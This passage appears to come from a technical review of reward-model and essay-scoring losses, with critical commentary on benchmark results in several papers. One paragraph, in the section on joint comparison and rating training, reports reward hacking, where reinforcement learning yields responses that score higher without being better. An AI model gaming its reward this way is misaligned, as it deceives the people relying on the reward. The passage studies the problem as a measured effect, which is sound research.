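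In the researchers' tests without the penalty, thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled quickly. With λ = 0.1, they moved in jumps between stable periods, and the researchers did not use model versions saved during a jump, because their rewards were unreliable. The researchers state that the penalty guarantees a finite solution, but this isn't quite right for the extreme grades, because a grade-3 pair always has a lower loss at a larger difference, even with fixed thresholds. In practice, the middle grades probably keep the scale from growing, because their loss rises when the difference gets too large.

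### Results on two benchmarks

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of the two HelpSteer datasets and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Both benchmarks measure order agreement on response pairs with a known better response. The "ordinal" columns below give results for the likelihood loss with symmetric thresholds.

| Model and dataset | RewardBench: margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordinal | RM-Bench: margin | Ordinal |
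|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.843 | 0.657 | 0.651 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.694 | 0.779 | 0.607 | 0.647 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.625 | 0.637 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.650 | 0.676 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.699 | 0.749 | 0.620 | 0.601 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.764 | 0.609 | 0.615 |

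The ordinal loss beat all three hand-set losses in three of the six RewardBench settings and four of the six RM-Bench settings. The margin loss won the other two on RM-Bench. The ordinal loss averaged 0.785 across the six RewardBench settings, compared with 0.768 for the scaled loss, and 0.638 across the six RM-Bench settings, compared with 0.628 for the margin loss. Symmetric thresholds beat asymmetric ones in ten of the twelve comparisons.

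These leads are small, and each figure comes from a single training run. In a separate experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues retrained the Llama model on HelpSteer2 after moving some or all of the grades up or down one level at random. Its RewardBench score was 0.843 with the original grades, 0.828 with a quarter of them moved, 0.808 with three quarters moved and 0.846 with all of them moved. Differences of two or three points between losses could therefore easily be due to chance.

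The same experiment suggests that the exact grades contribute little to order agreement. Moving a grade by one level never reverses a preference, though it can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. Replacing grades with random ones does reverse preferences, and it lowered the score to 0.757 when half were replaced and to 0.532 when all were.

### Error sizes and exact grades

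Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the ordinal model with one trained on the plain loss, which the benchmark tables leave out. Both were Llama models trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the plain model misordered 433 pairs and the ordinal model 282, or 35 per cent fewer. In the pairs it misordered, the plain model scored the worse response higher by an average of 3.827, compared with 0.501 for the ordinal model, a difference of 87 per cent. The researchers conclude that the ordinal model is much better calibrated.

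The fall in the number of errors is meaningful, but the 87 per cent figure compares scores on different scales. The threshold penalty keeps the ordinal model's scores small, while nothing comparable limits the plain model's. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.501 without changing the order of any pair. The largest errors were about 20 for the plain model and 2.5 for the ordinal one, roughly five times the average error in both cases, so the two sets of errors may differ in little more than scale. A fair test would divide each model's errors by its typical score gap, or fit a temperature to each model on held-out pairs and compare the log losses.

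The paper gives two very different rates for predicting the exact grade, which, according to its appendix, refer to different data. A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 predicted the exact grade for about 55 per cent of that dataset's validation pairs and came within one level for 85 per cent. One trained on HelpSteer2 predicted the exact grade for 29.7 per cent of 448 held-out pairs and came within one level for 72.5 per cent. With that many pairs, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. The lower figures are safer to rely on, because the researchers also used validation data to choose which version of a model to keep.

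The researchers also used the 448 test pairs to compare learning the thresholds during training with fitting them afterwards. To fit them afterwards, they froze models trained with the three hand-set losses and fitted thresholds to the models' score differences.

| Training loss | Thresholds | Mean error in levels | Exact grade | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled | fitted afterwards | 2.667 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
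| Margin | fitted afterwards | 2.181 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label | fitted afterwards | 1.725 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Ordinal | learned jointly | 1.060 | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Joint training clearly did better here, but the comparison puts post-hoc fitting at a disadvantage. The researchers fitted the thresholds on the same pairs that had trained the models, which makes the fits overconfident, as explained earlier. The margin model's error was 0.994 on the training pairs and more than twice that on the test pairs. Two of the three post-hoc models were right less often than the 14 per cent expected from picking one of the seven grades at random, which suggests that their thresholds didn't transfer. The joint model also learned its thresholds on training pairs, and its error also more than doubled, from 0.443. Refitting all four models' thresholds on held-out pairs would show how much of the joint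 model's advantage comes from better scores.

### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, question whether the reward values themselves matter. They start from best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards leaves that choice unchanged. A reward model for this purpose therefore needs only what they call order consistency, which means giving the truly better of any two responses the higher reward.

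Nobody can observe the true order of responses, only annotators' judgments. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and prove that a model which almost always agrees with the annotators also mostly agrees with the true order. The guarantee is weak at realistic levels of noise. If a model agrees with 99 per cent of judgments, the theorem guarantees at best that it orders 60 per cent of pairs correctly. At 95 per cent agreement, the figure is about 11 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The argument from best-of-N sampling doesn't depend on this theorem.

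If only the order of responses matters, the loss doesn't have to compare two scores. Sun and colleagues propose labelling every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0, then training an ordinary classifier on single responses and using its output before the sigmoid as the reward. The classifier can be of any kind, including decision trees, which are awkward to train on score differences. It estimates how often a response wins against its likely opponents. Better responses to the same prompt win more often, so the estimate puts them in the right order. Across prompts, the estimate also depends on how strong the opponents are. A response with a true score of 2 beats an opponent with a score of 0 in 88 per cent of comparisons, but beats one with a score of 3 in only 27 per cent.

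Over 12,000 runs compared the Bradley-Terry loss with a classifier, using responses from six language models to prompts from two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing reward models served as annotators, with errors in 5 to 38 per cent of verdicts. The learned reward was then used to pick the best of 500 responses, and the annotator model scored the choice. The classifier generally did better, but the Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the verdicts were wrong.

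The classifier's advantage is surprising because the simulated errors followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which should have favoured the Bradley-Terry loss. The advantage may come from how the two methods behave with limited data. The reward models were small networks or trees on top of fixed text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), so the result may not hold when a whole language model is trained as a reward model.

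Other uses of rewards need more than the order:

| Use | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several responses | Order within each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | Relative sizes of the gaps within each prompt, and often their overall scale |
| Adding the reward to a score for length or safety | Gaps on a known scale |
| Accepting or blocking responses at a fixed cut-off | Values comparable across prompts |
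| Reporting the chance that people prefer one response | Pair calibration |

Reinforcement learning changes a language model to raise its average reward, which depends on the reward values and not just their order. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 0 half the time and 1.8 half the time, an average of 0.9. The first model has the higher average. Replacing every reward r with exp(r) keeps the responses in the same order but changes the averages to about 2.7 and 3.5, so the second model now has the higher average.

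The spacing between rewards still matters after they are standardised. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. With rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the third response gets a signal of 0.45. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 10 have the same order, but the third response's signal becomes −0.32, so training makes it less likely. The zero point matters less, since adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change which behaviour gets the highest reward.

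The scores from a plain Bradley-Terry loss can still be good enough for selecting outputs and for reinforcement learning. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with this loss on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer. They report gains of up to 19.3 per cent from selecting traces by reward and up to 3.9 per cent from reinforcement learning.

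### Comparisons across prompts

Annotators nearly always compare responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts can make annotators' judgments more accurate. Typical response quality varies between prompts, so two responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, and an annotator is less likely to misjudge which is better.

In one example, the quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and a typical annotator correctly judges 67.5 per cent of comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If average quality also varies across prompts with a variance of 1, the total variance doubles and accuracy rises to 72.5 per cent for comparisons between responses to different prompts.

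In the researchers' simulations, cross-prompt pairs, which compare responses to different prompts, led to better reward models. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, which the researchers arranged by taking the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. It mostly disappeared when they paired the best of the ten with the worst, though cross-prompt pairs did no clear harm. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked ones, so cross-prompt pairs might also help with ordinary datasets.

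However, the simulated annotators scored responses to all prompts on one scale. A person asked whether a poem is better than an explanation of tax law may have no such scale, and the theory assumes that the error rate depends only on the difference in quality. Tests with human annotators are needed to settle this. The experiments also do not show whether cross-prompt pairs give all prompts a common zero point. Best-of-N sampling compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change which response is selected.

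Widely separated pairs give reliable orderings, but they also have a drawback if the score values matter, because they give less accurate differences than close pairs. Sun and colleagues show that with enough data, a neural network trained on the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true score differences. The error in a difference is roughly the error in the predicted probability p divided by p(1 − p). If the probability is off by half a percentage point, the difference is off by 0.02 when p is 50 per cent, but by about 0.5 when p is 99 per cent.

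### Training on comparisons and ratings together

One way to get informative values is to add ratings of single responses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, give one network two outputs. The first is a preference score s, trained on comparisons. The second is a list of ratings a, for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, trained on human or machine ratings r. The loss is the sum

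L = −ln σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) + ‖a − r‖²

with each term averaged over its own dataset. The two datasets need not contain the same responses, which is convenient because comparisons are much easier to collect than detailed ratings. This resembles the two-output networks described earlier for search ranking.

The next table shows the RewardBench accuracy (%) of Gemma-2B, a small language model. For the rating output, the response with the higher average rating counts as preferred.

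| Training data | Preference score: trained alone | Trained jointly | Ratings: trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons, HelpSteer2 ratings | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| 400,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback ratings | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |

Both outputs of the joint network improved, so the ratings helped the model order responses even when the final score ignored them. Part of the gain may come from the extra data, since each model trained alone used only one of the two datasets. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the outputs of two separately trained models, which together used the same data as the joint network. In a best-of-N test with prompts unlike the training data, this average did worse than the preference model alone, while the joint network did better. Sharing the network therefore seems to contribute to the gain, in addition to the ratings.

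The models were also tested for reward hacking, in which reinforcement learning produces responses that earn high rewards without being better. With the plain preference model, the reward kept rising while the score from a larger reference model rose and then fell. With the joint model, both rose throughout. The reference was itself a reward model, so this result shows agreement with a stronger model rather than with people.

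Zhang and colleagues explain the robustness with a theorem that a response's average rating is at least c·s − ε, where s is its preference score and c and ε are constants. This guarantees decent ratings for high-scoring responses only if ε is small, which the theorem doesn't establish. For bounded scores, some ε large enough to satisfy the inequality always exists, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

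The paper also reports that its 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 88.8 for a model ten times its size. The lead is tiny, and the smaller model was trained on 40,000 comparisons in addition to the ratings that both used.

### Probabilities over a fixed set of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the scale into the output itself. The model assigns each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The chance that the chosen response beats the rejected one is the chance that a rating drawn for the first exceeds one drawn for the second:

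P(chosen above rejected) = Σ_k p_chosen(k) · P(rejected below k)

For example, suppose the scale runs from 1 to 3. The chosen response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three ratings, and the rejected one has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chosen response wins with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63, and the loss is −ln 0.63, or 0.46. The two ratings tie with probability 0.26, which the loss doesn't count as a win. A response that divides annotators can have high probabilities at both ends of the scale, which a single score can't represent.

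A fixed scale alone doesn't make the ratings meaningful. If the model is certain of its ratings, the loss is zero whether it gives the two responses 2 and 1, 3 and 2, or 3 and 1. The gradient also pushes chosen responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, so a mediocre response that beat a terrible one drifts upwards. The paper therefore labels some responses good, normal or bad and trains the model to keep each one's probability within the matching part of the scale. These labels act as anchors like those described in the previous section.

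The anchors hardly changed how the models ranked responses. Average accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 74.2 to 73.9 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model and rose from 73.1 to 73.8 per cent for the 72-billion-parameter model. This is expected, because benchmarks made of comparisons don't measure whether a model puts good responses in the right part of the scale. The anchors may still be well worth having in a system that blocks bad responses, even if they don't improve accuracy.

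### A judge of single answers trained on comparisons

The reward models so far turn a response directly into numbers. Another kind, the generative judge, is a language model that writes a critique and then a verdict. Judges that compare two responses at a time are accurate but slow when there are many responses to rank. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, train a judge that scores one response at a time, using only comparisons as training data. It works as follows:

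1. For each comparison, the judge writes several critiques of each response, usually four, and ends each with a score.
2. A score for the chosen response earns +1 if it exceeds the rejected response's average score by more than a margin δ, and −1 otherwise.
3. A score for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the chosen response's average by more than δ, and −1 otherwise.
4. GRPO makes the critiques and scores that earned more than others for the same response more likely.

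Suppose the judge gives the chosen response scores of 7, 8, 6 and 8, which average 7.25, and the rejected response scores of 5, 7, 6 and 6, which average 6. With δ = 0, three of the chosen response's scores receive +1 because they are above the rejected response's average. With δ = 1, only the two 8s receive +1 because a score must be more than 1 point above that average. Song and colleagues set δ from the annotators' grades, using 0 for "better" and 1 for "much better". This applies the same idea as the margin loss, except that a score already above the margin receives no more for rising further.

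This limit was essential. When the researchers used the Bradley-Terry probability as the reward instead, the judge kept getting slightly more reward for widening the gap between scores. Its scores for the same response varied more and more, and training collapsed. Dividing rewards by their spread within each group, as GRPO does, probably made this worse by turning small differences in reward into full-sized updates.

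They also left out pairs graded 0 or 1, the slight preferences. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter judge, this raised average accuracy from 70.7 to 72.9 per cent, and margins based on the grades raised it to 74.0. Ordinal regression keeps the slight preferences and learns how strong a preference they indicate, so it would be useful to test whether it can recover information that this method discards.

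The next comparison used the same 21,000 pairs and 32-billion-parameter base model for every method. Accuracy is the average over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons in areas such as mathematics and coding.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression with squared error | 68.9% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 71.6% |
| Single-answer judge (IRPM) | 77.1% |
| Judge that compares two answers | 77.7% |

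The single-answer judge performed nearly as well as the pairwise judge and much better than the Bradley-Terry model. Some of that advantage comes from writing a critique before scoring. Without critiques, the smaller judge's accuracy fell by 2.4 points. The judge is slower than a Bradley-Terry model, which produces its score in a single step.

Because the judge writes its score as text, it often gives two responses the same score, as it did in 8.2 per cent of benchmark pairs. Averaging eight scores for each response cut ties to 0.47 per cent and raised accuracy over four benchmarks from 77.2 to 81.4 per cent.

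Song and colleagues describe the scores as comparable across sets of candidate responses. This is true in the sense that adding a candidate doesn't change the scores of the others, as it can when a judge scores a whole list at once. But the training compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't ensure that an 8 for a poem means the same as an 8 for a proof. Song and colleagues claim consistency only for ranking responses to a fixed prompt.

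## Grading essays and short answers

A reward model can pick good responses without a meaningful scale, but a student needs a grade. Essay scoring therefore tests whether a ranking loss still helps when the output has to match human marks. Most papers measure the match with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two sets of grades) / (the same quantity after pairing the grades at random)

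Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it depends on both order and scale. Suppose human markers give the grades 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and a model grades every essay one point too high. The model orders the essays perfectly, but its QWK is only 0.57.

### Adding a ranking loss to regression

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring Performance via Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT, a small language model, on ASAP, a public set of 12,978 school essays on eight topics. They combined squared error with ListNet, a ranking loss that compares all 16 essays in a batch at once. The weight of squared error in epoch e of 30 was about

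1 / (1 + exp(15 − e))

and the ranking loss had the rest. Squared error therefore had under 1 per cent of the weight at epoch 10, half at epoch 15 and over 99 per cent at epoch 20. In effect, the model learned to rank first and to grade afterwards.

Averaged over the eight topics, QWK was 0.756 with the ranking loss alone, 0.768 with squared error alone and 0.794 with both. The ranking loss, ListNet, depends on the distances between marks as well as their order, which may help explain why it did well alone. In its usual form, it converts the marks and the predicted scores into two softmax distributions and is lowest when every score equals its mark plus the same constant. The model's outputs and the rescaled marks were both limited to the range from 0 to 1, which leaves little room for a constant shift.

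Wang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in their 2022 essay scorer. Their ranking loss is zero for a correctly ordered pair and equals the difference in predicted scores for a misordered pair or a pair with tied marks. Giving every essay the same score would bring this loss to zero, so other losses have to keep the scores apart. Wang and colleagues used squared error and a similarity loss, which compares the pattern of scores in a batch with the pattern of marks. Adding the ranking and similarity losses to squared error raised QWK from 0.788 to 0.790. Their reimplementation of Yang and colleagues' method did not reach the published result.

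### How REC-CBM grades an answer

REC-CBM, the grading system of Zhao and colleagues, applies the pairwise logistic loss to rubric dimensions instead of the final grade. It is a concept bottleneck model, which means the grade depends on the text only through a few human-readable predictions, in this case levels on rubric dimensions such as factual correctness and clarity. A teacher can inspect each level, change it and see the effect on the grade.

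Training has two stages. The first teaches the model to predict rubric levels:

1. A text encoder reads the question, the student's response and any reference answer, and represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers.
2. For each rubric dimension, a learned query decides how much weight each token gets. The weighted average of the tokens represents the evidence for that dimension.
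3. A linear classifier turns the evidence into a probability for each level. The expected level serves as the score.
4. For each dimension, the program forms the pair set within the batch and applies the pairwise loss to the expected levels.
5. The update reduces the cross-entropy of the levels plus λ times the ranking loss.

The second stage freezes all of this. It divides each expected level by the highest level, so scores run from 0 to 1, and passes the results through an error-correction layer. A linear classifier then predicts the grade.

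Zhao and colleagues used batches of eight responses, so a dimension with five levels has at most 25 valid pairs per batch. Some pairs may compare answers to different questions.

They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1.0. These weights are smaller than they look because the formulas sum the cross-entropy over dimensions but average the ranking loss. With eight dimensions and λ = 1, each dimension's ranking loss has an eighth of the weight of its cross-entropy. Such a small weight is unlikely to bias the expected levels much, but it also limits how much the ranking loss can improve them. Seven of the nine values were best in at least one experiment, so the results probably don't depend much on λ.

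### The error-correction layer

The correction layer treats each predicted level as a noisy measurement of a hidden true level. With a single dimension, it multiplies the prediction by

v / (v + n)

where v is the variance of the true levels and n is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the layer halves every prediction. With several dimensions, it multiplies the whole list of predictions by a matrix A, so a reliable dimension can adjust a noisy one. Training learns the variances and the links between dimensions. Two additional losses keep the corrected levels close to the rubric labels and penalise unnecessary links.

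Under the layer's assumptions, this correction minimizes squared error. However, A is the same for every response and the grade classifier that follows is also linear, so multiplying by A and then by the classifier's weights W is the same as multiplying once by WA. Because A is invertible, a classifier without the correction layer could compute the same grades. Any benefit must therefore come from how the layer affects training, for example by discouraging extreme weights.

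### How the rubric labels were made

The three datasets had final grades but no rubric labels. MOCHA contains answers to reading-comprehension questions, and ASAP 2.0 is a newer essay collection than the one described above.

| Dataset | Responses | Dimensions | Levels per dimension | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohler (short computer-science answers) | 2,273 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| ASAP 2.0 (essays) | 17,292 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
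| MOCHA (reading comprehension) | 31,069 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Three experts chose the dimensions and described each level. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then labelled every response. They were given the question, the reference material and the rubric, and had to quote evidence for each label. When a response fell between two levels, they were told to choose the one with less support, which is odd and may be a mistake for "the lower level". The experts reviewed the labels independently and settled disagreements by discussion and majority vote.

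The datasets needed about 374,000 labels in all. At five seconds each, checking them once would take one person over 500 hours. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the experts changed a label or disagreed with one another. REC-CBM's high accuracy on the rubric dimensions may therefore come partly from imitating GPT-4o and Gemini.

### Results of REC-CBM

Zhao and colleagues trained REC-CBM with five encoders and compared each version with the same encoder trained to predict the grade directly. The table shows macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each grade and gives rare grades the same weight as common ones. All figures are averages over five training runs.

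| Encoder | Mohler: direct | REC-CBM | ASAP 2.0: direct | REC-CBM | MOCHA: direct | REC-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.529 | 0.580 | 0.485 | 0.466 | 0.463 | 0.486 |
| BART | 0.507 | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.520 | 0.472 | 0.497 |
| GPT-2 | 0.416 | 0.615 | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.419 | 0.486 |
| RoBERTa | 0.563 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.545 | 0.514 | 0.530 |
| T5 | 0.564 | 0.547 | 0.508 | 0.486 | 0.478 | 0.500 |

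REC-CBM has the higher F1 in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The paper's appendix gives 11 but lists only three exceptions, so 12 is correct. The median gain is 2.2 percentage points. Explainable models often lose accuracy, so a system that explains its grades would be attractive even with no gain.

Part of the gain may come from the rubric labels, which the direct models did not have. A plain concept bottleneck model trained on the same labels is a fairer comparison. REC-CBM beat it with every encoder on every dataset, by a median of 6.3 points on Mohler and 1.9 points on each of the other two. The Mohler figure is the least certain because its test set has only about 227 answers, which gives accuracy a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of test answers alone.

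REC-CBM also had the highest F1 for predicting rubric levels in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was BART on ASAP 2.0, where REC-CBM scored 0.513 and three other concept models scored between 0.515 and 0.573.

The paper also compares REC-CBM with language models that graded from instructions, without training on the datasets. On Mohler's six grades, Qwen2.5-14B was right 7 per cent of the time and Llama-3-8B 16 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy this low suggests that the models used the scale differently from the human markers, not that they couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Giving Mistral-7B three graded examples raised its accuracy from 33 to 40 per cent on Mohler and from 39 to 56 per cent on MOCHA, but lowered it from 38 to 28 per cent on ASAP 2.0. All three models are small and several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current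 models.

### What the ranking loss contributed

Zhao and colleagues call their ranking term "ordinal pairwise concept calibration", but they report only accuracy and F1, which measure neither order nor calibration. Both metrics penalize a grade of 0 for a top answer no more than a grade one level too low, so the ranking loss might have prevented many large errors without changing either metric. QWK or a rank correlation would have shown the effect on order, and comparing expected levels with the average labels would have tested scale calibration.

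The ablation removes each component in turn, but the results are shown only in a bar chart without numbers. According to the text, removing the ranking loss lowered accuracy slightly, and removing the dimension-specific queries lowered it more. The largest drop was on MOCHA, where removing both nearly halved the accuracy. This is weaker evidence for the ranking loss than it seems, because removing both leaves a plain concept model with the error-correction layer, and the plain model without that layer did well on MOCHA. The failure therefore seems to come from the correction layer, which needs one of the other two components to work properly.

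In one experiment, replacing the predicted rubric levels with the correct labels raised grade accuracy from about 0.70 to 0.75 on Mohler, from 0.64 to 0.70 on ASAP 2.0 and from 0.72 to 0.75 on MOCHA. Even perfect levels added only 3 to 6 percentage points, so a ranking loss that makes the levels slightly more accurate can't improve the grades much. These figures are rough because the grade classifier was trained on predicted levels instead of correct ones. The starting accuracy for MOCHA is also higher than the best MOCHA accuracy in the main results, which is 0.642.

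A worked example of an answer to "What is a linked list?" contains two further mistakes. The first is in the scale. According to the text, the highest level is M = 3 and the program divides each expected level by 3. The expected readability level of 2.907 would then become 0.969, but the example shows 0.954, which is (2.907 − 1)/2, so the program must number the levels from 0 to 2. Anyone reimplementing the system should do the same, because dividing labels of 1 to 3 by 3 would turn the lowest level into 0.33 instead of 0.

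The answer scores higher for readability than for terminology, and higher for terminology than for correctness. The paper's second mistake is to present this order as the structure that the pairwise loss was trained to enforce. The loss compares different answers on the same dimension, never different dimensions of the same answer, so nothing in it favours readability over correctness.

### Ranking first and grading afterwards

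A ranking loss can also be used before a grading loss instead of alongside it. Hallaç and Oğul (2026), in *Pair2Score*, tested this on 3,911 essays by English learners, with marks from 1 to 5 in half-point steps for grammar, vocabulary and syntax. They first trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of essays, using the pairwise logistic loss. Most pairs had marks at least one point apart, and each essay appeared in about five pairs. They then discarded the part of the model that computed the ranking score and trained the rest to predict marks.

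They tried eight versions, which differed in the number of pairs, the length of the ranking stage and how the grading stage used the result. The table compares these with a model that skipped the ranking stage.

| QWK | Grammar | Vocabulary | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking stage | 0.679 | 0.614 | 0.647 |
| Average of the eight versions | 0.666 | 0.602 | 0.635 |
| Best of the eight versions | 0.682 | 0.620 | 0.650 |

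Eight versions of the model with a ranking stage were tested on three traits, and only 4 of the 24 resulting averages beat the model without that stage. The paper emphasises a more favourable count, in which at least one of the eight versions beat the simpler model in 11 of 15 tests (three traits on five test sets). But if all nine models were equally good, the best of the eight would beat the simpler model in about 13 of the 15 tests. This count is therefore no evidence that the ranking stage helped, and on average the stage seems to have made results slightly worse.

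The length of the ranking stage made a clearer difference. Training for one pass through the pairs instead of up to ten improved QWK in all eight comparisons for grammar and vocabulary, but lowered it in three of four for syntax. Hallaç and Oğul conclude that the ranking stage helps, if at all, by giving the grading stage a better starting point. Longer training on pairs may specialise the model in ranking, which is not its final task.

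### Comparing an essay with graded examples

The models so far process one essay at a time. A language model can instead read two essays together and decide which is better. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-Then-Score*, trained one model to make such comparisons and another to give the final mark. For each topic they chose up to five reference marks and two essays with each mark. The system then works as follows:

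1. The first model, the ranker, compares the new essay with the two reference essays nearest the middle of the scale, in both orders, which makes four comparisons.
2. If the new essay is better, the ranker moves to a higher reference mark. If it is worse, the ranker moves to a lower one.
3. The search ends with a short list of possible marks.
4. The second model, the scorer, reads the essay and the list and gives the final mark.

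With five reference marks, this method takes up to 12 comparisons and one scoring step. The ranker learns to write the number of the better essay, using the same training method as for any other text. It doesn't use the pairwise logistic loss or give essays numerical scores. The graded essays act as anchors, so the score needs no further conversion to a mark.

On the original ASAP essays, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached a QWK of 0.798 with the method, compared with 0.781 when trained to give marks directly. For a Mistral model, QWK rose from 0.783 to 0.794. NPCR, an older method that compares each essay with up to 50 reference essays, has a published QWK of 0.817. On HSK, a set of 8,597 essays by learners of Chinese, the new method reached 0.765, compared with 0.746 for direct marking and 0.568 for NPCR.

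Much of the gain on HSK depends on measurements such as word counts and sentence lengths, which the researchers added to the essays the ranker read. Without them, QWK was 0.751, only 0.005 above direct marking. One of the eleven HSK topics also accounts for over 40 per cent of the total gain.

The ranker had already been trained on the scorer's training essays, so its lists for them would almost always contain the right mark, and the scorer would learn to rely on the lists too much. Cai and colleagues therefore deliberately added errors to the training lists. The scorer did best when these lists contained the right mark 15 percentage points less often than the ranker's lists for test essays.

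They also tried simpler ways to combine the two tasks on HSK. Training one model to score and then to rank gave a QWK of 0.752, but the opposite order gave only 0.509. Marking five essays at once gave 0.656. Yang and colleagues' model also learned to rank first and succeeded, but it produced a number for each essay in both phases, while this one had to switch from naming the better essay to writing a mark.

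Training took about two hours on two data-centre graphics cards. Each model took up to 12 seconds to grade an essay on one card, so grading 1,000 essays could take over three hours.

### Fitting scores to a language model's verdicts

Both the ranker and the scorer need essays that someone has already graded. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, used no human marks at all. Their method relies on an ordinary language model's verdicts:

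1. Choose 5,000 pairs of essays on the same topic at random.
2. Ask the language model which essay in each pair is better, then ask again with the essays in the opposite order.
3. If the two verdicts disagree, or either is a tie, record a tie.
4. Train RankNet on the results, with a target of 1/2 for ties. Its input is a text embedding of each essay.
5. Stretch the scores so that the lowest gets the bottom mark and the highest gets the top mark.

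The next table compares this method with two others that used the same language models without training. In direct marking, the model gave each essay one mark. In trait marking, it marked several qualities separately, and the program combined the marks. Spearman's correlation measures only the order, while QWK also depends on the scale. TOEFL11 is a set of English learners' essays, each given one of three grades.

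| Essays and language model | Direct: QWK | Spearman | Traits: QWK | Spearman | Pairs: QWK | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP, GPT-4o | 0.509 | 0.585 | 0.491 | 0.589 | 0.653 | 0.732 |
| ASAP, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.194 | 0.245 | 0.391 | 0.574 | 0.670 | 0.728 |
| TOEFL11, GPT-4o | 0.238 | 0.285 | 0.532 | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.730 |
| TOEFL11, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.356 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.712 |

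On ASAP, comparing pairs of essays greatly improved their order. On TOEFL11, trait marking ordered the essays almost as well as comparing pairs did, and most of its disadvantage in QWK came from how its scores were converted to grades. Fitting cut-points to a few graded essays could probably recover much of that difference. The advantage of comparing pairs is therefore smaller than it appears from QWK alone, at least when a model marks several traits.

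Stretching the scores is the weakest step, because the whole scale depends on the highest- and lowest-scoring essays. Suppose the rubric runs from 0 to 4 and the scores from −3 to 3. An essay with a score of 1 gets 2.67, which rounds to 3. Adding an outstanding essay with a score of 6 lowers the first essay's mark to 1.78, which rounds to 2, although its score hasn't changed. Shibata and Miyamura acknowledge that the marks will be wrong if the set contains no very good or very bad essays. Including a few essays with known grades would fix this but require some human marking.

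Swapping the order of the two essays changed GPT-4o's verdict in 10 per cent of ASAP pairs and 17 per cent of TOEFL11 pairs, and Mistral-7B's in 43 and 51 per cent. Among ASAP pairs with different human marks, GPT-4o agreed with the human order 80 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 72 per cent. Yet GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B produced about equally good final rankings, probably because each essay took part in many comparisons and the network averaged out the errors.

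Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of queries but barely changed QWK for the better models. GPT-4o's QWK went from 0.649 to 0.653 on ASAP and from 0.648 to 0.645 on TOEFL11. Mistral-7B's rose from 0.510 to 0.536 on TOEFL11. A short trial that measures how often verdicts change when the order is reversed can show whether the second query is worthwhile.

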